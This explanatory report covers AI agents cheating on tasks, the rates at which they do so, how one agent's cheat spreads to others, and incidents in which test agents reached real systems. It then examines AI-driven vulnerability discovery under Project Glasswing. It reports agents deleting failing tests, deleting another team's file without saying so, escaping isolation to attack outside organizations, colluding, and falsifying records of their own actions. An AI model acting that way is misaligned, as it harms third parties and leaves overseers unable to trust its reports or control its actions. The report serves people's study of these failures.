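Sometimes the weakness is a gap in a written rule, which lets an agent reach a forbidden result through permitted steps. Sometimes a test accepts incorrect work. *ImpossibleBench*, a set of coding tasks built to measure this, gives the example of an agent that deletes failing tests instead of fixing the bug. An agent may also have wider permissions than its job needs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. Isolation can also fail, letting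 an agent in a supposedly sealed environment reach outside systems.

Narrow permissions and effective isolation limit the damage an agent can do, no matter what it tries. Rules and tests are harder to get right because someone has to specify exactly what they want. Gaps in these rules and tests resemble logic flaws.

### A gap in an airline's rules

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, published in November 2025, gives a harmless example from a customer-service benchmark called τ2-bench. The model played an airline service agent, and a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to move a trip by two days. The airline did not allow flight changes on those tickets, so the benchmark expected the model to refuse.

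The model found another rule that let all passengers change cabin, including those in basic economy. It proposed upgrading the customer first and then changing the flights, which the rules allowed for every other class of ticket. The customer would pay more but could travel on the new date. The benchmark scored this as a failure.

Anthropic called the solution legitimate, but added that in other contexts a clever path around an intended limit could count as reward hacking. Whether it counts here depends on the purpose of the rule. The upgrade did what the airline intended if the rule was meant to make passengers pay for flexibility, but it revealed a gap in the policy if the airline wanted to stop anyone with a basic economy ticket from changing flights.

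In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of a second loophole, in which the model did not count cancelling and rebooking as a modification. Using either loophole lowered the model's score, so it was not exploiting the benchmark to get a better mark. Anthropic thought the model was acting out of empathy for the customers. The behavior stopped when Anthropic reworded the policy to say it was meant to prevent any modification, direct or indirect. Stating a rule's purpose can close gaps its author did not foresee, provided the agent respects that purpose.

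### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, began publishing rates of cheating on ordinary tasks in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios use 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it.

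| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four downloadable models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With so few repeats, small differences mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its gap with GPT-6.2 Astra could be partly luck. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be luck. Even at the lowest rate, a company that gave GPT-6.2 Astra 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect it to cheat on about 80 of them. Most office work probably offers fewer openings for cheating than Gray Swan's scenarios, though.

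Cheating rates vary widely across other tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby data. The rate at which models took these shortcuts ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks.

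We have less evidence from real use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents, including 237 of unauthorized access and 217 of reward hacking. A language model sorted the complaints and rated 79% negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. Nobody has verified them, and we can't calculate how often these problems occur without knowing how many tasks went well.

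### Ability, training or the scenario?

A model might cheat less because it can't find the shortcuts, because its training discourages using them, or because a particular test offers few that suit it.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment in which researchers trained two small models on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 types that were not in the training. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B exploited less than 5%. The models were about equally able to find exploits and differed mostly in whether they used them unprompted.

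AISI's results also suggest that ability doesn't explain how often models cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that in AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. According to CyberScoop, AISI found no relation between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and researchers suspect that training methods are responsible. Gray Swan's scores fit this explanation, since Claude Opus 5 cheated over three times as often as its successor. But a more capable model can also finish more tasks honestly, which gives it less reason to cheat. The scores alone therefore can't show that training caused the drop.

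The ranking of models may also change from one set of tasks to another. OpenAI's models have the lowest rates in Gray Swan's tests, but in the experiments described below, several of them copied a teammate's cheat and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. A third group, Hu and colleagues, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking exercises and found that the strictest warning cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although warnings increased it in four models.

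A low cheating rate is therefore weak evidence about how many gaps a model could find. A model asked to look for gaps may find many more than it would during ordinary work.

### How one agent's cheat spreads

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that read one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on what happens when one team member cheats. Vaid preregistered each experiment, recording its design and planned analysis before running it. About four fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

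Each agent received a programming problem from *ImpossibleBench* in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent either failed the faulty test or reported it, while a cheating agent made its code pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

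In most of the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests and "rejected" if not. The table shows results for gpt-5.6-luna from several of the experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share who cheated |
|---|---|
| Only the problem | 7% |
| The problem and a statement that code passing the tests is accepted | 44% |
| A record containing only honest work | 4% |
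| A record containing an accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |

In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced most of this cheating to one sentence about how acceptance worked.

Some other models also cheated more often after seeing a single accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

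Vaid considers two explanations. The label may act as permission, or the record may simply show agents a method that works. The drop from about 94% to 68% after a one-line reversal supports the first, because the code agents saw stayed the same. But many agents also copied cheats labeled as rejected, which suggests the method matters too.

Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating if they spoke up early. When nobody had marked the cheat as accepted, one warning in the team's chat cut the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once someone had marked it as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. In another experiment, a second warning cut the number of cheats from 12 in 80 to 2.

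Cheating also spread when Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and no code was labeled as accepted. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents who cheated on the first problem rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later, compared with 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Copying may not explain all of this, because in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

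The habit of cheating did not always last. When a new problem came in the same conversation, agents cheated 70% of the time if they had seen an accepted cheat and 32% of the time if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

These experiments cover one kind of task, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so they can't show how often cheats arise and spread in real companies. They do show how a team can make a weakness easier to exploit, since once one agent finds it, the others only have to read about it.

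### When agents reached real systems

In 2026, agents in several hacking tests reached real outside systems. They had instructions to break into something, so this was not ordinary work, but nobody had asked them to attack real organizations.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents, involving seven runs of four Claude models. Each agent was doing a capture-the-flag exercise with a fictional target. According to their prompts, the agents had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had left the connection open, which made the incidents possible. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise, so the agents had to decide what counted as a target.

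In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public repository of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model then gained access to a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognized that the target was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise.

Anthropic at first thought that the models had mistaken the internet for a simulation, but changed its mind after rerunning parts of the incidents with edited evidence. Making it clearer that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behavior as reckless pursuit of the task and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had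 done.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so the 30% may overstate how often they would act this way on a real network. Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of agent runs and found no others as severe, though many of those runs would have had no internet access, and an earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four.

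The weakness was sometimes a permission wider than the task needed, rather than a failure of isolation. In an AISI test described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took unauthorized actions there.

The largest incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran the ExploitGym benchmark with tens of thousands of agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them, which should have been isolated from one another, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They used a shared service that was not designed to keep users apart. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

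Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks. ExploitGym's estimate implies that roughly 270 to 360 of its flaws cannot give an attacker the required control. An agent assigned one of those flaws could pass only by deceiving the scorer.

The agents soon had a way to produce the hidden string for any task. But they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained it by exploiting the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to defeat that check. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check, and the string alone would have been enough. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. Together, the agents got further than any could have alone.

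Unlike the Claude models, these agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it evaluated. It had to rely heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, and warns that these reviewing agents were often unreliable.

A stricter scorer might have made matters worse, since the agents went to such lengths over a check they only expected. They had no honest way to finish. One of the four Claude incidents also began after the model could not abort its task. Vaid's instructions told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete a problem, and 93% of those working alone followed the rules even though they could not pass honestly. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise with no permitted solution and conflicting signs of whether the systems were real. It has since added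 a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests.

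## What changed when large firms got a stronger search tool first?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of large organizations, but not to the public, so that the organizations could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The program, called Project Glasswing, is the closest thing so far to an experiment on whether a head start in searching helps defenders.

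Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself. Over 40 other organizations received the model. Many of the partners had already been using it for several weeks. IBM joined in May, and on 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations, as it reported in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

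### Thirteen firms with access and 267 without

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the number of flaws published by two groups of firms before and after the model's launch in April. The twelve launch partners and IBM had access to the model, while 267 Chinese firms did not, because Anthropic's terms barred them from all its models. The second group helps separate the effect of access from other changes over the same period. The main comparison runs from October 2025 to September 2026, six months either side of the launch.

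Mosk's basic equation, in words, is

log(1 + *N*) = the firm's usual level + the month's general level + *β*

*N* is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a month, and *β* applies only to firms with access, from the month they got it. The firm's usual level accounts for lasting differences, such as Microsoft publishing far more than a small router maker. The month's general level accounts for changes that affect all firms alike. *β* therefore measures the extra growth at firms with access. Attributing that growth to the model assumes that, without access, disclosures at these firms would have grown by the same percentage as at the other firms.

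Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784. Since *e*^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures by the firms with access rose by about 120% relative to those of the Chinese firms. The firms with access had averaged 29 disclosures a month each, so the increase is about 36 per firm per month. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 40% to 240%.

The raw average rose much more, from 29 to about 116 a month. Microsoft and Google account for roughly 70% of that increase, whereas the main estimate gives each firm's percentage growth similar weight. Using a method that gives large firms more weight, Mosk found that disclosures roughly tripled relative to those of the Chinese firms.

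### What the firms disclosed

The increase covered every type of flaw that Mosk measured.

| Type of flaw | Monthly average per firm before access | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|
| High impact | 14 | 150% |
| Confirmable by an automatic test | 13 | 130% |
| Everything except memory-safety flaws | 20 | 115% |
| Usable over a network without an account | 5 | 110% |
| Not confirmable by an automatic test | 16 | 105% |
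| Memory-safety flaws | 8 | 90% |
| Present in many versions of a product | 19 | 80% |

A flaw is "high impact" if the damage part of its standard severity score is above the median. These flaws rose to about two and a half times their earlier level, so trivial bugs don't explain the firms' higher counts. The differences between rows are too small to rank the types of flaw, since the estimate for memory-safety flaws alone could be anywhere from about 20% to 195%.

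More surprisingly, the number of flaws that no automatic test can confirm doubled. These include missing permission checks and broken login systems, which fuzzers rarely report. A firm may have an advantage in finding such flaws in its own product, because its staff know what the program is meant to permit. But Mosk sorted flaws by type, not by how they were found, so the figures can't show how many of these an AI model found.

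Flaws that the firms' own staff found rose from about 4 to 32 a month per firm, accounting for about a third of the total increase. This is probably an undercount, since public records don't name a finder for about a quarter of these firms' flaws.

The firms might also have been clearing out old reports. To check this, Mosk measured the time from when a flaw's CVE number was reserved to when it was published. A backlog should contain many flaws that had waited for months, but the number that had waited over 90 days did not rise, and the median wait fell from 75 days to 22. The shorter wait is evidence against a backlog, but it doesn't prove that firms were repairing flaws faster, because a firm may reserve a number only once its fix is ready.

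### Was it Mythos Preview?

With only 13 firms in the group, one or two could have produced the whole result. Mosk estimated the effect separately for each firm and tested the average of the 13 estimates, which gave a *p*-value of 0.002. The estimated rise stayed between about 100% and 140% whichever firm was left out. A check that pretended the launch had happened a year earlier found no effect. The increase is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

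It is harder to tell how much of this came from Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose large American companies that could also afford to search with other AI models. Google's security team, for example, built its own search system around its Gemini models in early 2026. According to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), two versions of Chrome then included fixes for 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. Google credits AI systems for this but does not mention Mythos Preview. Mosk's estimate is still about 100% when Google is excluded.

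Microsoft also used several models. A spokesperson said that its unusually large April release did not reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries, according to CRN's *Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*. By May, Microsoft's own staff were finding a larger share of the flaws, many with a new scanner that combined several AI models. Microsoft writes in *A note on this month's Patch Tuesday* (2026) that the rise in reports is "not driven by any one model".

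Flaws found by outsiders suggest the same. Individuals with no listed employer should not have had access to Mythos Preview, but the number of flaws they found in these firms' products rose from about 11 to 33 a month per firm. Mosk estimates a rise of about 75% relative to similar finds at the Chinese firms. Something other than access to the model must have contributed, most likely the AI tools that anyone could buy. Cloudflare, an internet services company that had Mythos Preview, reports that other leading models found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs" when it ran them in the same way, but were worse at combining several minor bugs into a serious attack.

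Mosk tested one such alternative. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the Chinese firms couldn't use that either. When Mosk allowed for a separate jump in February, the rise he attributed to Mythos Preview fell from about 120% to about 63%.

Mosk also found a smaller rise, only about 40%, when comparing the 13 firms with a second group of 26 large non-Chinese firms, which could buy most of the same AI tools. The rise was statistically significant on one test but not on another. It was smaller partly because this comparison had to stop in May, before the June expansion, and the rise measured against the Chinese firms was also smaller in the first two months than later.

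The 40% could also be too low, because some of the 26 may already have had the model. Anthropic has never named the 40 or so extra organizations that got access at the launch. Mosk counts Cloudflare among the firms without access, but Anthropic described it as a partner in May. Oracle, another of the 26, went from 28 disclosures a month to 67 after the launch and to 719 after the expansion. Firms outside the original 13 were evidently finding far more flaws by the summer, whether Oracle had Mythos Preview or another tool.

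The Chinese firms raise a different problem because, since 2021, Chinese law has required companies to report flaws to the government within two days and has restricted what they can share abroad. The law can't by itself explain a change in April 2026, since it applied both before and after the launch. But a new order to keep flaws secret could explain one, because it would make the firms with access look better by comparison.

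Mosk found no sign that Chinese vendors disclosed fewer of their own flaws after the launch. They published 62 a month, up from 46. Researchers outside China can also publish flaws in Chinese products through independent bodies. If the vendors had cut back, the share published that way should have grown, but it fell from 63% to 61%. Mosk acknowledges that public data can't reveal flaws that never reached a public database.

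The Chinese firms are also much smaller. Two thirds of their disclosures came from five companies, mainly router makers, and most of the 267 firms rarely published anything. When Mosk used only the 27 best-known Chinese technology firms, the estimated rise was about 90%.

The 120% therefore looks like the combined effect of Mythos Preview, other strong American models and the money to run them, compared with firms that had weaker Chinese models. Mythos Preview's own contribution was probably smaller. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI was also paying for defensive searches, through a program called Daybreak.

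### Where outside researchers went

Searching a company's code for bug bounties becomes less profitable if the company's own AI finds the flaws first. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers whom vendors or public records had credited with finding a flaw in 2024, and compared those who had worked mostly on the 13 firms' code with the rest.

After the launch, researchers who had worked only on these firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected from the trend among researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. Their chance of reporting anything in a given month did not change, so they seem to have moved to other code instead of giving up. Security may therefore have improved at some firms that never had the model.

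The numbers behind these percentages are small. Most outside researchers are rarely credited with a flaw, and for those who had specialized in the 13 firms' code, the 57% drop comes to about one fewer report per person every two years. Their reports on that code had also begun to fall gradually in 2025. Another possible reason for the move is that Google changed its rewards for Chrome bugs. By March 2026, Chrome's security team had received more bug reports than in all of 2025, so it began to favor finds that its own search was missing.

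Total outside reports to the 13 firms tripled, from about 18 to 54 a month per firm, and most of the increase came from people who had no credit in 2024. Cheap AI tools may have brought in newcomers faster than competition from the firms' own searches drove experienced researchers away.

### Did attackers lose anything?

More disclosures could help attackers, as Rescorla warned, or hurt them by removing flaws they were using or would soon have found. Mosk looked for both effects in two catalogs of exploited flaws, one from CISA and one from the security company VulnCheck.

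| Measure, for the firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Share exploited within one month | Fell by about two thirds, from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Fell by about two thirds, from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when published | Fell by about 70%, from 1.2% | Fell by about 60%, from 1.4% |
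| Number exploited | Too few Chinese cases for a reliable estimate | No clear change |

A falling share proves little by itself. Suppose that a firm publishes 500 flaws a month and attackers use seven of them, or 1.4%. The firm then gets a better search tool and publishes 1,000 more flaws that no attacker knew about. Attackers still use the same seven, but these are now less than 0.5% of the total. The share has fallen by two thirds, and the attackers have lost nothing. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 1.4%.)

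Something like this seems to have happened. The 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch.

Mosk defines zero-days as flaws that attackers were already using on the day of publication. Their share fell, but Mosk found no clear change in their number, which should also have fallen if firms had been finding these flaws before attackers did. The share is even easier to dilute because firms often learn of a zero-day when someone notices an attack, rather than by searching code. Adding thousands of flaws found by searching code therefore lowers the zero-day share "almost mechanically", as Mosk puts it.

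The tool may have had a real effect that these data are too limited to show. The 13 firms together have only about four zero-days a month, and Mosk's comparison of zero-day counts includes just two months after the launch. His estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of over 70% to a rise of over 80%. Before the launch, attackers had also already prepared most of the zero-days they used in 2026, so any benefit would take time to appear. Mosk calls the fall in the share "suggestive rather than established".

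Records of attacks are also incomplete. The first evidence that attackers had used a flaw typically came 175 days after publication for Chinese products, but on the day of publication for products from the firms with access. Only eight flaws in Chinese products met the three-month test in the main study period. The firms with access also detect some of the attacks on their own products. CISA's catalog depends less on those firms, and Mosk found the same pattern using it alone.

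The results are more informative about Rescorla's worry. Disclosures rose sharply without a detectable rise in the number of flaws under attack, although a moderate rise is still possible. The extra flaws looked no less useful to attackers than earlier ones. They received similar scores from a public system that predicts exploitation, and the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures.

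Mosk thinks that attackers may have limited capacity and exploit only the most rewarding flaws. If so, publishing many more flaws adds few attacks while that limit holds. AI agents could weaken the limit by making attacks easier. Mosk's data cover only the first few months after the launch.

### From findings to fixes

Public disclosures also probably leave out most of what the firms found. In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, at all levels of severity. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the flaws had not yet been disclosed.

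Some of the bugs these firms find may never appear in the public list. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with the model, including 400 of high or critical severity, but in Mosk's data it published about one vulnerability a month both before and after it got the model. Many of the bugs were probably in systems that Cloudflare runs itself, so customers had nothing to install.

Epoch AI (2026) counts only high- and critical-severity flaws disclosed by 21 organizations, some of which did not have early access. The organizations disclosed about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a previous monthly record of about 490. This delayed rise could have come from firms still working through their spring findings or from new searches with other tools.

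Anthropic has published more detail on its own search of open-source software. The counts below, which Anthropic (2026) gave on 2 November, cover all its models and all levels of severity.

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

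The outside firms judged 94% of the candidates they reviewed to be real, including flaws that somebody had already reported and some that maintainers do not plan to fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review, so some of those may be false alarms.

The models' severity ratings have proved less reliable than Anthropic's first check suggested, when specialists agreed with 89% of them. By May, reviewers had examined 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They judged 91% to be real, but only 62% to be high or critical. At that rate, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 open-source flaws that the model had reported as serious would be confirmed as such.

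Maintainers are even more skeptical. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examined Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, but Anthropic's summary claimed 421. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, which may explain some of the mismatch. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic expects people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Anthropic says publishing the details before users have installed the fixes would put those users at risk.

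Volunteer maintainers came under pressure, but Mosk found no sign that the large firms fell behind. He used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers, passes them to vendors, and records when it sent each report and when the vendor released a fix. Relative to other vendors, firms with access to the tool took no longer to release fixes than before, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to adopt the firms' fixes. These records omit flaws that a vendor has neither fixed nor disclosed, so a growing backlog inside the firms could have gone unnoticed.

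Mosk also could not observe when users installed the fixes. Google writes that Chrome's team needs one or two days to assess a flaw, fix it, and test and release the update. The browser then downloads the update automatically, but the update doesn't protect users until they restart the browser, and many put that off.

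## Which kinds of flaw do agents surface first?

Many people predict that agents will first find the flaws that a machine can easily confirm, so memory-safety flaws will come early and most logic flaws will come later.

When results are easy to check, an agent can test its guesses by running the program and correct itself many times without help. The searcher can then confirm the result without paying a specialist. Anthropic describes a search of a browser's JavaScript engine, the component that runs code from web pages, in which Claude Opus 4.6 reported a memory error after twenty minutes. While people validated and reported that one flaw, the model found fifty more inputs that crashed the engine.

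A model can also look worse at finding logic flaws than it is, because they take longer to check. In a hypothetical case, a model reports 200 possible memory errors and 200 possible logic flaws, and half of each are real. A machine confirms the 100 real memory errors overnight. A specialist who needs two hours for each logic flaw checks 20 in the first week and confirms about 10. At the end of that week, there are ten times as many confirmed memory errors as confirmed logic flaws, although the model found equal numbers of both. The counts would even out only after ten weeks.

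### What models could find, or where people looked

The flaws that AI found early on were mostly memory errors, as predicted, but the people running the searches had chosen to look for them. In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues said they had focused their search with Opus 4.6 on memory errors because these are relatively easy to validate.

In April, Carlini and colleagues gave four reasons for writing mainly about memory errors in their report on Mythos Preview, roughly in order of priority:

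- Operating systems, browsers and other critical software use programming languages that allow such errors.
- People have audited this software so often that the remaining bugs are a hard test of a model.
- Machines can confirm memory errors almost perfectly.
- The team already had long experience with them.

Ease of checking ranks only third on that list. Given the choice of software and its background, the team would have found many memory errors even if every kind of flaw had been equally easy to confirm.

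The same report says that Mythos Preview also found "a large number" of logic flaws. Some let strangers become administrators, and others let them log in without a password. According to Carlini and colleagues, the model could reliably distinguish what code was meant to do from what it actually did, but for logic flaws they no longer had a near-perfect way to confirm its reports. The logic flaws they had disclosed in web applications were still unfixed, so they published no details that outsiders could check.

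By November, Anthropic's disclosure dashboard listed 95 CVEs, each labeled by type of flaw. Of these, 65 are memory errors, and another 12 are failures to check a user's identity or permissions, or to verify a certificate or digital signature. Sorting the 95 by each project's main programming language shows how much the mix of flaws depends on which projects are searched.

| Main language of the project | Memory errors | Other flaws |
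|---|---|---|
| C or C++ | 64 | 15 |
| Languages that prevent most memory errors, such as Java, Go and PHP | 1 | 15 |

The result in the second row is almost inevitable because those languages prevent memory errors. The overall share of memory errors therefore depends mostly on how many C and C++ projects Anthropic searched. The list also isn't a representative sample, because three projects account for 37 of the 95 entries and flaws whose disclosure period has not ended are missing.

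The dashboard's severity ratings do suggest that the effort of checking mattered. Ten of the 12 failed identity, permission and signature checks are rated high or critical, compared with 31 of the 65 memory errors. A team that needs people to confirm such logic flaws has good reason to focus on the most serious ones. With only 12 cases, though, the difference could have another cause.

Results from stronger models fit a simple version of the prediction less well. Mosk found that, at the firms with early access to Mythos Preview, flaws no automatic test can confirm rose about as fast as the rest. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports what Google thinks may be the first case of criminals using AI to discover a zero-day and build an exploit for it. The zero-day was a logic flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of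 identity besides a password. According to Quartz (2026), Google considers language models well suited to finding such flaws because they can reason about what a developer intended and notice contradictions in the code.

However, a login bypass is a logic flaw that is easy to check for. Anyone who gets into an account without the second login factor knows that something is wrong, and a script could test for it. The same is true of a program that accepts a forged certificate. Nearly all software shares these rules, so a searcher doesn't have to learn them for each program. The Graylog flaw was different, because recognizing it meant knowing whose access tokens each user was allowed to create. The prediction may therefore work better if it separates flaws by how hard it is to know the rule they break, rather than by whether they are memory errors or logic flaws.

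*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) partly tests what happens when findings are checked without any effort from the searcher. It uses a different set of 95 CVEs, all found by the AI system of AISLE, the researchers' employer. The researchers gave simple AI analyzers the source code and told them which files to examine, and a separate model judged whether each report matched the known flaw. The best result was 65 of the 95. The flaws that every model missed were concentrated in C infrastructure code, the same kind of software in which the early searches had found so many memory errors. Flaws can evidently be hard to notice even in code where they are easy to confirm.

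This test has its own bias because it includes only flaws that AISLE's system had already found, so it leaves out the flaws that are hardest for AI to find. C infrastructure code may also be difficult because people have searched it for decades and removed the easier flaws.

### Other reasons a flaw might surface early

**Resemblance to past flaws.** An agent that has read about one mistake may recognize the same mistake elsewhere. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe how Opus 4.6 failed to find a flaw in a document-processing program by fuzzing it or reading its code. The model then came across an old security fix and found another place in the program that still had the same problem.

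Park and Yun (2026) tried this on a much larger scale in *Agentic Fuzzing*. They gave agents about 750 past bugs from one browser's JavaScript engine and had them look for new bugs with the same underlying cause. In about a month, the agents found 40 bugs, three of which others had already reported. That is roughly one new bug for every 20 past ones. Four of the bugs earned a total of $35,000 in bounties. Past bugs from the first engine also led the agents to 18 new bugs in two other engines, so the similarity between bugs did not depend on shared code.

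Several of these were complex logic flaws that fuzzers rarely find. In one case, two parts of the engine stored a number in too small a space, but in different ways. Completely different inputs triggered the two errors, so a fuzzer that starts from one input is very unlikely to reach the other. Google's AI had found the first error, but the second remained until Park and Yun's agents found it.

These results support the resemblance explanation, but they don't show how many of the 40 bugs the same agents would have found without past bugs to start from. Counting flaws by type can also be misleading. Park and Yun cite the engine's developers, who say its vulnerabilities are rarely memory errors to begin with. Most are logic errors that an attacker can turn into memory errors. A study that classifies flaws by final effect would count many of these logic errors as memory errors.

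Agents find many flaws by reading source code, so flaws in open-source software might surface first. Most published finds are in open-source software, but this may be partly because researchers can more easily get permission to search it and publish the results. Carlini and colleagues report that a model also found flaws in closed-source browsers, operating systems and smartphone software, after first reconstructing approximate source code.

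Bajaj and colleagues found a reproducible memory error in a closed-source driver, which is software that lets an operating system control a device. In one run, they forgot to start the tool meant to translate the driver into a more readable form, but the agent used a more basic tool and still found problems. The researchers also observe that agents do better with good translation tools. Missing source code therefore seems to make a search harder without preventing it. A fairer test would give the same agents the same program with and without its source.

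Fuzzers first find flaws that ordinary input can reach, because those get tested more often. Several early AI finds were hard to trigger with ordinary input. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues describe a smart-card program with an unsafe line that fuzzers had seldom run because an input had to meet so many conditions to reach it. They also describe an image-library flaw that depends on an unusual property of a compression method, so fuzzers could have run every line of the library without triggering it. Bajaj and colleagues' agent had to write one side of a complicated network conversation to prove that a flaw was real.

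Researchers probably publish examples like these because they are striking. Developers had also already used fuzzers to find and fix many of the easily reached flaws in well-tested software, so the agents had few left to find. In software that nobody has fuzzed, agents may well find the easy flaws first.

One possible explanation is that agents first find flaws in code that had received little earlier scrutiny. The smart-card flaw fits this, but the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD does not, because people had audited that system carefully. Carlini and colleagues think models have an advantage here because they can search nearly every important file, including those a person would skip, assuming somebody had already checked them.

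How many flaws agents find in a program may depend more on the kind of scrutiny it has already had than on the amount. Agents still found many flaws in operating systems and browsers after years of fuzzing and human review, but Mythos Preview found little in curl, which other AI tools had already searched. Curl may have had few flaws left, but the result also fits the idea that searchers of the same kind tend to find the same flaws.

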